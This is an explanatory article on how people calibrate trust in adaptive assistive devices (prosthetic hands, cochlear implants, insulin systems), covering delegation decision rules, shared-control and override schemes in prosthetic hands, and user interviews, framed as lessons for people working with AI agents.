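# Trust calibration in adaptive assistive devices and its lessons for AI agents

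## Trust, reliance and the three devices

An adaptive assistive device makes up for a lost or impaired function of the body and adjusts its own behavior during use. Three kinds are in everyday use. A myoelectric prosthesis is an artificial hand or arm controlled by electrical signals from the user's remaining muscles. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses for the auditory nerve of a person with severe hearing loss. A closed-loop insulin system measures the glucose level of a person with diabetes and adjusts the insulin dose to match. All three make some decisions for the user and give the user some way to override them, by replacing, canceling or counteracting what the device would have done. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a person through software tools or accounts, divide decisions between machine and user in much the same way. People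 who use agents therefore have to judge when it is safe to let the machine act without stepping in, as users of these devices have done for years.

### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary for that question comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and it developed around cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two opposite errors operators make. Misuse is relying on automation too much and failing to catch its errors. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause of it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of both. In a case of misuse, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers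 and lost the benefit of them.

Lee and See trace much of this to trust, which they treat as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behavior. For a driver using a navigation app, trust is the expectation that the app will route well on a trip where it could fail, and reliance is following its directions without checking them. Reliability is how often those directions are right on a given kind of road. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with reliability from one situation to the next, so that the driver follows the app through town but checks a map before turning onto a farm track. A driver who over-trusts the app follows it where it is likely to fail, such as down a flooded lane. A driver who under-trusts it ignores it where it would choose a better route, and sits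 in a traffic jam it had routed around.

Lee and See distinguish overtrust, which is an attitude, from the misuse it can lead to. Later usage is looser. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, use "over-trust" for the overreliance itself. The distinction still matters when interpreting evidence, because trust alone does not determine what people do. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so isn't worth the effort. Someone with no alternative may rely on a device they distrust. A prosthesis user who never turns on an automatic grip might doubt it, or might just be tired of making the muscle signal that starts it. Wischnewski and colleagues also record a philosophical objection to describing people as trusting automation at all, which is that we feel betrayed when trust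 fails, and an object cannot betray anyone. They reply that users often treat automated systems as if they had intentions, which is enough to make the attitude worth studying.

Calibration alone is a weak standard for trust. If a navigation app is right on 80% of trips, a driver who is 80% confident in it on every road is well calibrated on average but can't tell when to check the map. This driver's trust lacks resolution, Lee and See's term for how finely trust separates high capability from low. They also describe two kinds of specificity. Trust with high functional specificity attaches to a particular function, so a driver can believe the app's route but doubt its arrival time. Trust with high temporal specificity changes with circumstances, so it can drop on the morning after a storm.

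More trust is not always better. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) treats a moderate to high level of trust as healthy and the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign. The study used 938 survey answers from people who had watched short videos about facial recognition for policing or payments, so the ratings reflect expectation more than experience. No fixed range can suit every system, because near-complete trust is reasonable for a device that fails once in a million uses but reckless for one that fails once in ten.

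### When to let the device act

How much reliance is right depends on what errors cost. A simple rule is to let the device act when the expected cost of its errors is below the expected cost of one's own errors plus the effort of acting. Write *d* for the device's error rate, *u* for the user's, *C* for the cost of an error and *a* for the effort of acting. The device should act when

*d* × *C* < *u* × *C* + *a*

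Suppose the device errs 5% of the time and the user 8%, and that an error counts as a loss of 10 and the user's effort in acting as a loss of 0.2. The average loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 if the device acts and 0.08 × 10 + 0.2 = 1.0 if the user does. Letting the device act is better as long as its error rate is below 10%. This threshold is higher than the user's own error rate because letting the device act also saves the user effort.

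Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, developed a fuller version for fault detection. It counts misses and false alarms separately, assigns each its own penalty, and weights them by how often faults occur. This matters when one kind of error is far worse than the other, as with insulin.

Watching the device also takes effort. Counting that effort as *m*, the left side becomes *d* × *C* + *m*, and in the example delegation remains the better choice only while *m* is below 0.5. Monitoring can offset some of this effort by catching errors before they do harm. If a watchful user catches half of them and can correct them with no further effort, the expected loss from the device's errors falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so watching is worthwhile only while *m* is below 0.25. Above that, the user does better not to watch, though this is uncomfortable advice.

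The 5% is an average, which can hide situations where the device errs much more often. If five situations in six are easy, and the device errs in 2% of those and 20% of the hard ones, its overall error rate is still 5%. Suppose the user errs 8% of the time in both kinds. Always delegating gives an average loss of 0.5 per action, as before. A user who delegates only in the easy situations has an average loss of 0.2 in those and 1.0 in the hard ones, or 0.33 overall. A user who also delegates five times in six, but at random, has an average loss of 0.58, which is worse than always delegating.

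That last user relies on the device exactly as often as the ideal user does, but on the wrong occasions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It separately measures the loss from relying too much or too little and the loss from failing to tell which recommendations to follow. In the example, the whole extra loss of 0.25 is of the second kind. A study that only counted how often people accepted the machine's choice would miss it.

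People do not follow the rule even when someone else does the calculation for them. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students viewed about 200 slides of terrain for three quarters of a second each and judged whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier. After each judgment, they saw an automated detector's answer. At the end, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own decisions or the detector's in ten randomly chosen trials, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct decision. Among the students who had learned that the detector had done far better, 81% chose their own.

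The pattern reversed when students saw the detector's answer first. In that experiment, they erred on 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong and 13% of those where it was right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpreted as more misuse than disuse. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, because one measured judgments on each slide and the other measured a single choice at the end. Still, the comparison suggests that a person can rely on a machine when making individual judgments but refuse to delegate the task to it.

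In the framework that Dzindolet and colleagues draw from this, users compare the aid's reliability with their own, and they can misjudge both. People tend to overrate themselves. They also expect machines to perform well before they have used them. Before working with an aid, students expected an automated one to make about 14 errors in 200 trials and a human one to make about 46. The framework also includes effort, which the report discusses as cognitive overhead. If switching between manual and automatic control is a nuisance, people stay in whichever mode they started in.

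### The three devices

A myoelectric hand has to infer the movement its user intends from limited muscle signals. In the simplest scheme described in *A Review of Myoelectric Control for Prosthetic Hand Manipulation* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2023), electrodes on the skin pick up muscle activity, and the hand closes at constant speed once the signal passes a preset threshold. Proportional control varies the speed or force with the strength of the signal. Pattern recognition matches the shape of the signal to one of several learned movements. Commercial hands typically use only one or two electrodes, according to the 2025 paper *Autonomous slip control inspired by human physiology for improved shared control strategy*, so users switch between grips with unnatural signals such as tensing two opposing muscles at once. Users judge grip force largely by sight and sound. These limitations explain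 the interest in hands that control part of the grip automatically, and in ways to combine the automatic commands with the user's.

In a cochlear implant, a processor worn on the head analyzes sound from a microphone and drives 12 to 22 electrodes in the inner ear. An audiologist sets a lower and an upper limit of stimulation for each electrode, according to *Anpassung von Cochleaimplantatsystemen* (Baumann, Weißgerber and Hoppe, 2025), a German guide to fitting the devices. Within those limits the processor makes choices that no user could follow. One maker's strategy selects only the 8 to 12 channels with the most energy, out of as many as 22, at rates of hundreds of pulses per second or more. Software called a scene classifier makes slower choices, identifying the surrounding sound and picking a matching program. The scenes and automatic programs in *Cochlear implant microphone check using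 data logging* (2025) include quiet, speech in noise, echoing rooms and music.

The insulin system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump and an algorithm that connects them. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (Templer, 2022) distinguishes hybrid systems from fully closed ones. A hybrid system adjusts the basal insulin (the continuous background supply) and can add a correction dose. The user still has to enter meals and start the bolus, the larger single dose that covers them. A fully closed system doesn't require the user to do either.

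| | Myoelectric hand | Cochlear implant | Closed-loop insulin system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it senses | Muscle activity in the remaining limb; in some designs also a slipping object | Sound at the microphone | Glucose in the fluid under the skin |
| What it decides | Which movement the user intends, and how fast or hard to make it | Which program suits the surroundings; which electrodes to stimulate | How much background insulin to give and whether to add a correction |
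| How soon the user sees the result | At once, by eye | At once, by ear, but with no other program to compare | Insulin starts to act after 10–15 minutes, peaks at 40–60 and can last 4–6 hours |
| What an error costs | A dropped or crushed object, sometimes an injury | Missed words, unpleasant or tiring sound | Glucose too high, or too low, which can end in unconsciousness |
| How the user can take over | Send a new muscle signal, use the other hand, take the device off | Choose a program or volume by hand, take the processor off | Return to manual dosing, suspend the pump, eat sugar |

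The row on timing is the most relevant to calibration. Someone with a prosthetic hand sees dozens of grasps succeed or fail in a day, but a dropped cup alone does not show whether the hand misread the signal or the user sent a bad one. A cochlear implant user hears the result immediately, but after missing a sentence in a restaurant cannot know whether another program would have made it clear. The insulin user gets a glucose reading, but a reading at four in the afternoon reflects the combined effects of lunch, a walk and several doses. The user also cannot remove insulin from the body, and so has to eat to counteract a dose.

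### Why these users are informative

Most of what researchers know about calibrating trust comes from people who first used the machine that day. Wischnewski and colleagues collected 96 papers and counted 40 online studies, 61 laboratory studies and no field studies. All but one of the online studies recruited through crowdsourcing panels, and 29 of the laboratory studies recruited students. The tasks included screening bags, running a simulated juice plant and playing Pong. A participant in such a study often learns the machine's error rate from the experimenter, loses little by being wrong, and stops using the machine when the session ends.

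Device users have had much longer to form a view. *Everyday Auditory Environment Among Elderly Cochlear Implant Users* (Larsson, Löfkvist and Hallin, 2025) studied 73 people over 65 who had had their implants for ten years on average and wore them 12.9 hours a day. At that rate, the typical participant would have listened through the device for about 47,000 hours. Much of that listening demanded little of the device, since 57% of the time was spent in quiet and only 2.8 hours a day involved live speech. Prosthesis use varies more. *Prosthesis usability experience is associated with extent of upper limb prosthesis adoption* (Resnik, Borgia and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier surveys in which 52% of people with one amputated hand or arm, and 76% of those with two, wore a device at least eight hours a day.

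The consequences also fall on the user's own body, or on someone close to them. The survey by Resnik and colleagues includes an item on trust about whether people avoid using the prosthesis while caring for a baby. A laboratory experiment that offers a cafeteria coupon as a reward cannot reproduce those stakes.

People can stop using a device, so their continued use is a kind of evidence, which an experimenter's instructions would spoil. *Long-Term Home-Use of Sensory-Motor-Integrated Bidirectional Bionic Prosthetic Arms* describes two people who had touch-enabled bionic arms at home for two years. Toward the end they wore them about five hours a week, and both felt able to work and manage the day without any prosthesis. The 2026 review *Upper limb prostheses* finds that rejection rates remain high after a decade of technical progress, and that users often put reliability and ease of use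 ahead of dexterity. Templer reports that in one study of the MiniMed 670G, an early hybrid insulin system, 33% of users had given up its automatic mode within 12 months. They could still keep the pump, just as cochlear implant users can switch off automatic program selection and go on hearing, so giving up the automation is a separate decision from giving up the device.

Quitting is an unreliable sign of distrust, because people also quit for other reasons. The insulin users cited sensor trouble and difficulty getting supplies as well as fear of low glucose, and one of the two people with the bionic arms found hers heavy and uncomfortable after a while. People who quit also tend to be missing from the data. Larsson and colleagues wrote to 144 implant users and heard back from 83, and they suspect that people who seldom wear the device were less likely to answer. Surveys of long-term users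 therefore probably overstate how well founded trust was among everyone who started.

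## Dividing control of a prosthetic hand between user and machine

A prosthetic hand that does part of the grasping itself takes commands from the user's muscles and from software that reads sensors in or near the hand. These commands often differ, partly because a sensor can detect a cup but not whether the user means to drink from it or throw it away. Designers have to decide which command takes priority, when, and how the user can override the machine. Their choices affect how serious a machine error is and how easily the user can tell whether an error was theirs or the machine's.

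### From muscle signals to a command

The raw signal from a muscle swings rapidly above and below zero, so software first has to convert it into a measure of how hard the muscle is contracting. In *Impact of Shared Control Modalities on Performance and Usability of Semi-autonomous Prostheses*, Mouchoux, Bravo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021) took the root mean square of the signal (the square root of its average squared value) over windows of 150 milliseconds, then averaged it across eight electrodes. Their scale ran from a light contraction to 80% of the person's strongest contraction. The result set the speed of the chosen joint, a form of proportional control.

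With speed control, the user has to stop the movement at the right moment. Trout and colleagues, in *Shared Human-Machine Control of an Intelligent Bionic Hand Improves Grasping* (2025), instead use muscle signals to set the position of each finger. During calibration, the prosthesis runs through preprogrammed movements, and the participant tries to copy them with their own hand, intact or missing. Each finger bends and straightens four times. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, then relates the activity at 32 electrodes to finger positions. Its output for each finger runs from −1 (fully extended) to +1 (fully bent).

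The estimates are jittery, and they get worse as more fingers move independently. A little jitter hardly matters while a finger is moving through the air. But once the finger touches an object, a small change in its commanded position causes a large change in grip force, so the same jitter can crush a cup.

### What the machine can sense

Each fingertip of the hand that Trout and colleagues built contains an infrared proximity sensor and a pressure sensor, both embedded in silicone. The proximity sensor detects surfaces up to 1.5 millimeters away. A small neural network uses the readings to estimate how much further the finger has to bend to touch the object. Adding this to the finger's current position gives the machine's goal, which is the position at which the fingertip would just make contact. The goal stays fixed while the finger is touching the object. Each finger has its own goal,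 so the thumb can stop against a ball while the index finger is still closing.

A reviewer asked why the hand needed the proximity sensor, since a pressure sensor can also detect contact. Trout and colleagues replied that pressure readings came too late. The fingers moved so fast that the reading often jumped from zero to a very large value between consecutive samples.

A camera can help earlier in the movement. *Hand Grasp Pose Prediction Based on Motion Prior Field* (2023) describes prosthetic hands with cameras that guide finger shape or wrist angle before the hand reaches the object. But Mouchoux and colleagues point out that such systems choose a grip to suit the object, whereas people choose one to suit what they are about to do. Someone might take a mug by the handle to drink from it and by the rim to put it away.

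### Taking turns

The simplest arrangement gives control to one party at a time. In a 2019 design that Trout and colleagues summarize, the user's muscle signals brought the fingers to first contact. An automatic controller then took over and moved the other fingers to touch as much of the object as possible. Grips became more stable, but the controller applied the same force to everything, which is a problem because an egg needs a lighter grip than a hammer.

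In *Haptic shared control improves neural efficiency during myoelectric prosthesis use*, Thomas, Miller and colleagues (2023) had the machine copy the right grip force from the user. A motor on the upper arm gives haptic (touch) feedback, vibrating to signal how hard the hand is gripping. The user first lifts an object by controlling the grip with their muscles, guided by the vibration. If the lift lasts one second without a slip or a break, the controller stores the average force, the vibration stops, and a blue light on the prosthesis comes on. After that, a brief contraction makes the hand close until it reaches the stored force.

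The user can override the automatic closing in two ways. Sending an "open" signal with the wrist muscles stops the hand from closing but leaves the automatic mode on. Pressing the blue light, which is also a button, turns the mode off. The controller also turns itself off whenever the object breaks or slips, and it turns back on only after the user successfully completes a lift under muscle control. This rule is a crude substitute for calibrated trust because the outcome of a single lift decides whether the device has control.

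Thirty people without amputations tested the scheme in three groups of ten. In seven one-minute trials, they lifted a brittle object as often as they could, and a lift counted if it lasted three seconds. With ordinary muscle control, 190 of 531 attempts succeeded (36%). With only the vibration added, 208 of 522 did (40%), which was not a significant improvement. With automatic closing, 257 of 433 did (59%), and the object broke 31 times, compared with 81 under ordinary muscle control. The group with automatic closing made about a quarter of its attempts in manual mode, so the 59% measures the whole arrangement rather than the automation alone.

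The evidence on effort is weaker. "Neural efficiency" in the title is a score that compares successful lifts with mental effort, which Thomas and colleagues estimated from blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The score was higher with automatic closing than with ordinary control, but effort itself didn't differ significantly, either in the brain measurements or in the participants' own ratings. Another practical obstacle is that the controller got its force readings from a sensor inside the brittle object, and household cups don't have one.

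### When the machine is wrong

A user who takes turns with a machine needs a way to interrupt it, and Mouchoux and colleagues tested how much the form of the interruption matters. Ten able-bodied participants wore a prosthetic hand on the left forearm and reached for a box or a cylinder from the side indicated on a screen, while software turned the wrist to suit the grasp. A motion-capture system tracked the hand and objects, and participants pressed buttons to signal their intended movements, so that ordinary sensing errors would not affect the results. In some blocks of trials, the experimenters deliberately set the software's target wrist angle 30° or 60° off without telling the participants.

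The three schemes differed in when the machine acted and in what happened when the user gave a command:

| Scheme | When the machine acts | What a user's command does | Median time added by errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | When the user gives no command | Stops the machine until 1.5 seconds after the user's last command | 3.1 seconds |
| Simultaneous | Only while the user is moving a joint | Sets the machine to work on the other joints | 6.3 seconds |
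| Continuous | All the time, except on the joint the user is moving | Takes over that joint and leaves the rest to the machine | 9.1 seconds |

When the machine made no errors, all three schemes were faster than manual control. The simultaneous scheme was slower than the sequential one, apparently because it needed a command from the participant to respond to. Participants often sent an "open" command to a hand that was already fully open, just to get the wrist to turn.

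The simultaneous scheme became slower than manual control at an error of 30°, and all three schemes did at 60°. In the simultaneous scheme, a participant would correct one joint and move on to the next, and the machine would then turn the first joint back to the wrong angle. The participant had to keep correcting both until the hand was positioned to grasp the object. The sequential scheme avoided this because any command stopped the machine completely. Participants also had to press a button whenever they heard a beep. At the largest error, they reacted about as quickly in the sequential scheme as under manual control, but more slowly in the other two schemes.

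How much a machine error slows the user therefore depends partly on how the override works. Errors of the same size added about three times as much time in the continuous scheme as in the sequential one. By the rule for when to let a device act, a user could reasonably rely on the sequential scheme at an error rate that would make the continuous scheme a nuisance. In this experiment, the sequential scheme, which has the stronger override, was also no slower when the machine was right.

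The experiment was short, however. Each block had twelve trials, the first two of which didn't count, and the errors were constant within a block. With weeks of practice, a user might learn to anticipate a hand that always turned 30° too far, though errors that came and went would be harder to predict.

### A fixed blend

The alternative to taking turns is to combine the commands at every moment. The simplest way is a weighted average:

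output = *b* × user + (1 − *b*) × machine

Positions run from 0 for an open hand to 1 for a closed one, and *b* is the user's share of control. With *b* = 0.5, the hand goes to the midpoint between the user's command and the machine's. This is attractive because it halves the jitter from the user's signal.

Weighting the user and machine equally also halves the effect of the user's command, as Trout and colleagues show with two examples. Suppose the machine's goal is 0.5 and the user wants the hand at 0.6. A command of 0.6 would bring it only to 0.55. The user has to command 0.7, because 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6. Now suppose the machine's goal is 0.8 and the user wants the hand fully closed. Even the strongest command, 1, closes it only to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Opening is also limited, since a command of 0 leaves the hand at 0.4 as long as the machine's goal stays at 0.8.

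The range of positions that the user can reach is *b* wide, so a fixed blend can steady the hand only by limiting the user's ability to override the machine. In the second example, raising *b* to 0.9 lets the user close the hand to 0.98, but the blend then removes only a tenth of the jitter.

This would matter less if the machine usually had the right goal. An earlier study got better control from a fixed blend, but in a virtual task where the researchers gave the machine the target's location. Fingertip sensors provide only the point of first contact, where the grip force is close to zero. To hold something firmly, the user has to push past that point while the machine pulls back toward it. In preliminary work by Trout and colleagues, a fixed blend frustrated users and worsened performance with any object that needed more than the lightest grip.

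### Weights that change with distance

One way out is to let the user's share vary. Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, did this for two people with tetraplegia, or paralysis affecting all four limbs. They moved a robotic arm by means of electrodes implanted in the brain, so the user's signal was of a different kind, but the problem of combining it with the machine's was the same. A camera identified objects, and the software surrounded each one with a cone-shaped zone 25 centimeters long. Outside the zone, the user had full control of the arm's movement. Inside it, the user's share was

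*b* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(6.9 − 11.6 × *D*))

where *D* falls from 1 at the far end of the zone to 0 at the grasping position. The user's share is 99% at *D* = 1, 25% halfway in and 0.1% at the object. The reasoning is that a hand that keeps approaching an object probably belongs to someone who wants to pick it up.

Both participants moved objects more successfully with this help than without it. One also had to pick up a specified cube when a second cube stood 10 centimeters away, and lifted the correct one in 92% of trials, so the machine seldom carried the hand to the wrong target. Users could regain full control by steering out of the zone. Under the formula, however, steering out gets harder as the hand nears the target, and a user who changes their mind at the last moment has almost no control over where the hand goes.

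### Weights that depend on the point of contact

The scheme that Trout and colleagues published in December 2025 rescales the user's commands instead of reducing the user's share of control. When no object is within range of a finger's sensor, the finger follows the user's muscle signals alone. When the sensor detects a surface, the machine moves the finger until it touches and holds it there with almost no force. The user's full range of closing commands then covers only the remaining movement. If the finger meets a small object at 75% of its range, for example, the commands cover the last 25%. The same change in muscle signal then moves the finger a quarter as far, which makes the user's control four times as precise. An exponential curve further reduces the effect of weak commands.

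Leaving out that curve, the position of a closing finger is

position = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *u*

where *m* is the point of contact and *u* is the user's closing command, both between 0 and 1. In the first example above, the machine's goal is 0.5 and the user wants 0.6. A command of 0.2 is now enough, where the fixed blend required 0.7. In the second, the machine's goal is 0.8 and a full command closes the hand completely. The user's jitter shrinks as well, to half its size in the first case and a fifth in the second.

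The machine therefore positions the fingers, but the user alone controls how hard the hand grips, so it is still up to the user not to crush or drop a cup. To let go, the user signals the hand to open. In the University of Utah's account of the project, Trout says the aim was to avoid "the user fighting the machine for control", which fairly describes what happened to the participants whose wrists kept turning back.

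### What the tests found

Nine people with intact limbs and four with below-elbow amputations took part, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2025), a press release on the paper. All used a commercial hand fitted with the new fingertips. Participants with intact limbs moved a "fragile" block that counted as broken if the grip force passed a limit, and held a ball for as long as they could. Those with amputations had to hold a fragile object with less than 15 newtons of force (roughly the weight of 1.5 kilograms) without dropping it. Participants with amputations could practice for up to 15 minutes before each set of trials, while those with intact limbs had up to one minute.

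Petrova (2025), in *New AI system reduces the mental effort of using bionic hands*, reports that, compared with muscle control alone on the same hand, shared control led to fewer broken objects in the first task, and to fewer drops and longer holding times with the ball.

The participants with amputations also tried everyday tasks, such as moving an egg and picking up a sheet of paper. Trout and colleagues at first described these only in words. After a reviewer called that disappointing, they counted one person's attempts to lift a disposable cup, mime a sip and put the cup back. The cups gave way at about 7 newtons. Under muscle control, the participant failed all six times, crushing the cup in five attempts and dropping it twice. With shared control, the participant succeeded in four of six attempts. The average time to grasp and lift the cup fell from 9.7 to 7.6 seconds, but not significantly.

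Michigan Public (2025) quotes Trout as saying that four people could "very reliably" grasp the cup with the machine's help. The published count is less impressive, since one in three assisted attempts still failed. Twelve attempts by one person are also very little evidence. If the two kinds of control were equally good and four of the twelve attempts succeeded, all four successes would come under the same kind of control about 6% of the time.

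### The detection-response task

Trout and colleagues also used a detection-response task to measure how much attention using the hand required. While working with the hand, participants pressed a button as quickly as they could whenever they felt a vibration on the skin, which came at random moments. The more attention the main task takes, the slower the response. The beeps in Mouchoux and colleagues' experiment served the same purpose.

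In the main study, shared control sped up responses by 60 milliseconds for participants with intact limbs who were holding the ball, and by 120 milliseconds for participants with amputations, who were holding the fragile object. For comparison, Trout and colleagues separately tested six people with intact limbs, who responded in 250 milliseconds when they had nothing else to do, 440 while moving a very fragile object with their own hand, and 660 while moving it with a prosthetic hand under muscle control.

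Two of the three reviewers thought this was weak evidence of a lighter mental load. In reply, Trout and colleagues cited driving research in which a 50-millisecond change corresponds to a noticeably harder task. A 120-millisecond change is about the difference between operating a car radio while parked and while driving.

They also described the 60 milliseconds as a 29% reduction in cognitive burden. The percentage is presumably a share of the delay that the task added. It can't be a share of the whole response time, because 60 is 29% of about 207 milliseconds, and people took longer than that to respond even with nothing else to do. Trout and colleagues compare it to the 30% reduction from switching from a simple prosthetic hand to one's own. That switch saved 220 milliseconds, though in a harder task. Shared control probably frees some attention, especially for people with amputations,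 but the percentages make the gain look larger than it is.

### The reviewers' objections

In the reviews, which the journal published with the replies, one reviewer at first recommended rejecting the paper, and another objected that it made broad claims on the basis of four people with amputations, one measured task and few trials. Only two of the four normally used a myoelectric hand. The other two used body-powered devices, which work by cables and shoulder movements. Trout and colleagues softened their claims and noted that most earlier studies had tested one or two patients, usually in virtual tasks. They also argued that people with body-powered devices might gain the most, since some of them had avoided myoelectric hands because of the attention these require. That is plausible, but the study included only two such people, which is too few to establish it.

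The hardware is another limitation. The hand had 32 electrodes, far more than commercial hands use, and proximity sensors, which most commercial hands lack. Trout and colleagues expect simpler hands to benefit too, perhaps more, but they haven't tested this.

Another objection was that a machine that draws the fingers toward any nearby surface could interfere with fine movements. To screw a cap onto a bottle, a person has to keep adjusting the force and position of their fingers, and often has to let go and take hold again. The machine could disrupt each of these adjustments. Trout and colleagues had already conceded that the machine might close on an object the user didn't want to grasp. They considered this rare, because people usually reach and grasp in one motion, and said that the user could still open the fingers with some extra effort. That defense works better for picking up a cup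 than for screwing on a cap, where the fingers stay near a surface they should grip only some of the time. In the final version, they left tasks like opening a bottle or tying shoelaces to future research.

The objection most relevant to trust was that shared control makes it harder for users to learn from their attempts. People normally adjust their grip between attempts by comparing what they did with what happened. Under shared control, the result also depends on a machine contribution that the user can't observe directly. The same muscle effort closes a finger much further on a large object than on a small one. If a cup is crushed, this variation makes it even harder for the user to tell whether they or the hand was at fault, and so which to rely on less next time.

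Trout and colleagues agreed that this hidden contribution might impede learning, but suggested that a lighter mental load might help it. Their data can't settle the question. They found no improvement between the first and second blocks of trials under shared control in any of the three laboratory tasks. Under muscle control, participants did get better at moving the fragile block. They may simply have started with more room for improvement, but the result raises the possibility that the machine's advantage would shrink with practice.

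Trout and colleagues say that only a long trial at home can show whether the benefits last. *From Lab to Living Room* (Lerner, 2026) describes a first home trial of a bionic arm, which the University of Utah announced in September 2026. That trial uses a different device, which connects directly to the user's nerves.

### Autonomy that varies by phase

Blended control has no clear moment when control passes between user and machine, which is partly why the machine's contribution is hard to observe. Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Body, Two Minds*, instead divide a task into phases and give the machine a different role in each. Their device is a robotic hand with a camera, strapped to the forearm, for people who have lost the use of a hand. Users command it with head movements instead of muscle signals.

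In the first phase, the user moves the arm freely while the software checks the camera images for one of five tools it was trained to grasp. When a tool comes within reach, the second phase begins and the fingers close on their own, adjusting as the arm moves. Once the grip is secure, a headset announces "grasped" and control passes to the user. In the last phase, the user nods to make the hand start the tool, for example by squeezing a drill's trigger, and nods again to stop it. Shaking the head opens the hand at any time.

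This override is quick and works in every phase, but it ends once the hand is fully open, and the software can then grasp again. A user who has rejected a tool therefore also has to move the arm away from it, or the hand may pick it up again.

Forty-four people with two working hands used the device for five tasks, including drilling a hole, scooping ice cream and lighting candles. They completed the full set three times. The average time fell from 306 to 235 seconds. The success rate rose from 84.5% to 89.1%, but this increase was not significant. Participants rated the audio feedback highest of the system's parts, at 6.1 out of 7. It signals whether the user or the machine is controlling the fingers, as the blue light does in the scheme by Thomas and colleagues. Participants rated their trust that the system would behave safely at 5.3 out of 7.

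Each participant used a different version of the software in each round, in varying order. The most reliable version completed 93.6% of the jobs and the other two about 84%. Koczy and colleagues suspect that this version closed the hand only when the camera image closely matched its training examples, so users had to position the arm more carefully. It was also up to 31 seconds slower on average, but the difference was not significant. When participants chose the best version overall, 16 picked the most reliable and 16 the fastest, which had failed more than twice as often. Half of the 43 who answered chose whichever version they had used last.

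## What makes prosthesis users trust or distrust their hand

The participants who chose speed over reliability in Koczy and colleagues' experiment had two working hands and didn't need the device. Prosthesis users tend to put reliability first, and interviews help explain why. Nearly all of these interviews concern conventional myoelectric hands, where the user controls the grasp. When such a hand does something the user didn't intend, the cause is usually a misread muscle signal, electrical interference or a breakdown.

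### Second-guessing the hand

For *Experience of adults with upper-limb difference and their views on sensory feedback* (2022), Jabban, Metcalfe and colleagues surveyed 37 adults who were missing part of an arm, 62% of them from birth, and interviewed 15 of them by video. Twenty-one of the 37 used a prosthesis, six had given one up and ten had never had one. The study was about sensory feedback, artificial sensations from which the user can tell what the hand is doing, but the interviewees kept bringing up trust, by which they meant confidence that the hand was doing what they expected.

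One interviewee, given the pseudonym Kevin, described a hand that worked 90 or 95% of the time. Kevin always had to "second guess" whether it would do the job, which was part of the reason for not wearing it all day. When a hand fails once in 20 grasps, a user who can't tell which grasp will fail has to be careful in all 20.

The error respondents reported most often was dropping or crushing an object. The published figure is 37.5%, presumably of those who answered the question, since 37.5% of all 37 people would be 13.9. Respondents also worried about safety when holding babies and shaking hands, though they did not necessarily avoid doing so. Handshakes are awkward because people look at each other's faces, so the user isn't watching the prosthesis when it could hurt someone.

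Among current users, 86% kept track of the hand indirectly, by looking at it, feeling the motor's vibration through the socket or listening to the motor. The interviewees wanted to rely less on sight. They were monitoring the hand on every grasp, and the rule for when to let a device act takes that effort into account.

The users also frequently said they valued reliability more than extra functions. One, Guy, feared that sensory feedback would be "another thing that can go wrong". Others held back for fear of damaging an expensive hand. This reason for caution is different from doubting the hand's reliability, since someone may expect a grasp to succeed and still not want to risk the repair bill.

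Some people had expected too much. One interviewee, Laura, found her new prosthetic arm useless for what she had wanted to do with it, and felt the staff at her center had not listened. Several others imagined that sensory feedback would let them feel textures all over the hand, even though the survey had compared the sensation to a vibrating phone. The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments likewise expected few errors from a machine they had not yet used.

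### What changed with implanted electrodes

*Neuromusculoskeletal Arm Prostheses* (Middleton and Ortiz-Catalan, 2020) reports interviews with three Swedish men who had switched from a less reliable prosthetic arm to a more reliable one. All three had above-elbow amputations and had previously used myoelectric arms with electrodes on the skin. Surgeons then implanted electrodes on their muscles and nerves and connected them to a prosthesis anchored in the bone. When interviewed, the men had used the new system at home for two to six years. The implants made their commands clearer but did not make the hand more autonomous. The men still controlled it directly, with one muscle signal for each action.

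When one man used skin electrodes, electrical interference could make him drop things or make his elbow move when he walked past a stove, so he couldn't trust the arm to carry anything. After he got implants, the interference stopped, and he said "it's me who decides" when the hand opens and closes. He could now hold a knife in the prosthesis and cut with it. Another man carried a glass of wine, which he said he would never have done with the old arm.

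The man with the wineglass had also begun to explain errors differently. When his old hand opened or closed by itself, he accepted this as a limitation of the electrodes. When the new one did so, he blamed "a malfunction in the hand or software" and asked the engineering team to correct it. However, this is one man's account, and unlike most prosthesis users, he had engineers to report to.

All three men wore their new arms all day, even though each had seen the elbow or hand break down. One said he used his arm so much that it broke regularly. The elbow's weakness was at least easy to understand, because it could break under a heavy load or wear out.

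### Errors with and without a known cause

These accounts suggest that an error the user can't explain lowers trust in every task, because it might happen again in any of them, and that an error with a known cause lowers trust only in tasks where that cause is likely to be present. Someone who knows that the elbow gives way under heavy loads can stop lifting crates with it and still carry wine. Lee and See would call this functional specificity, since the user distrusts one function and not the whole arm.

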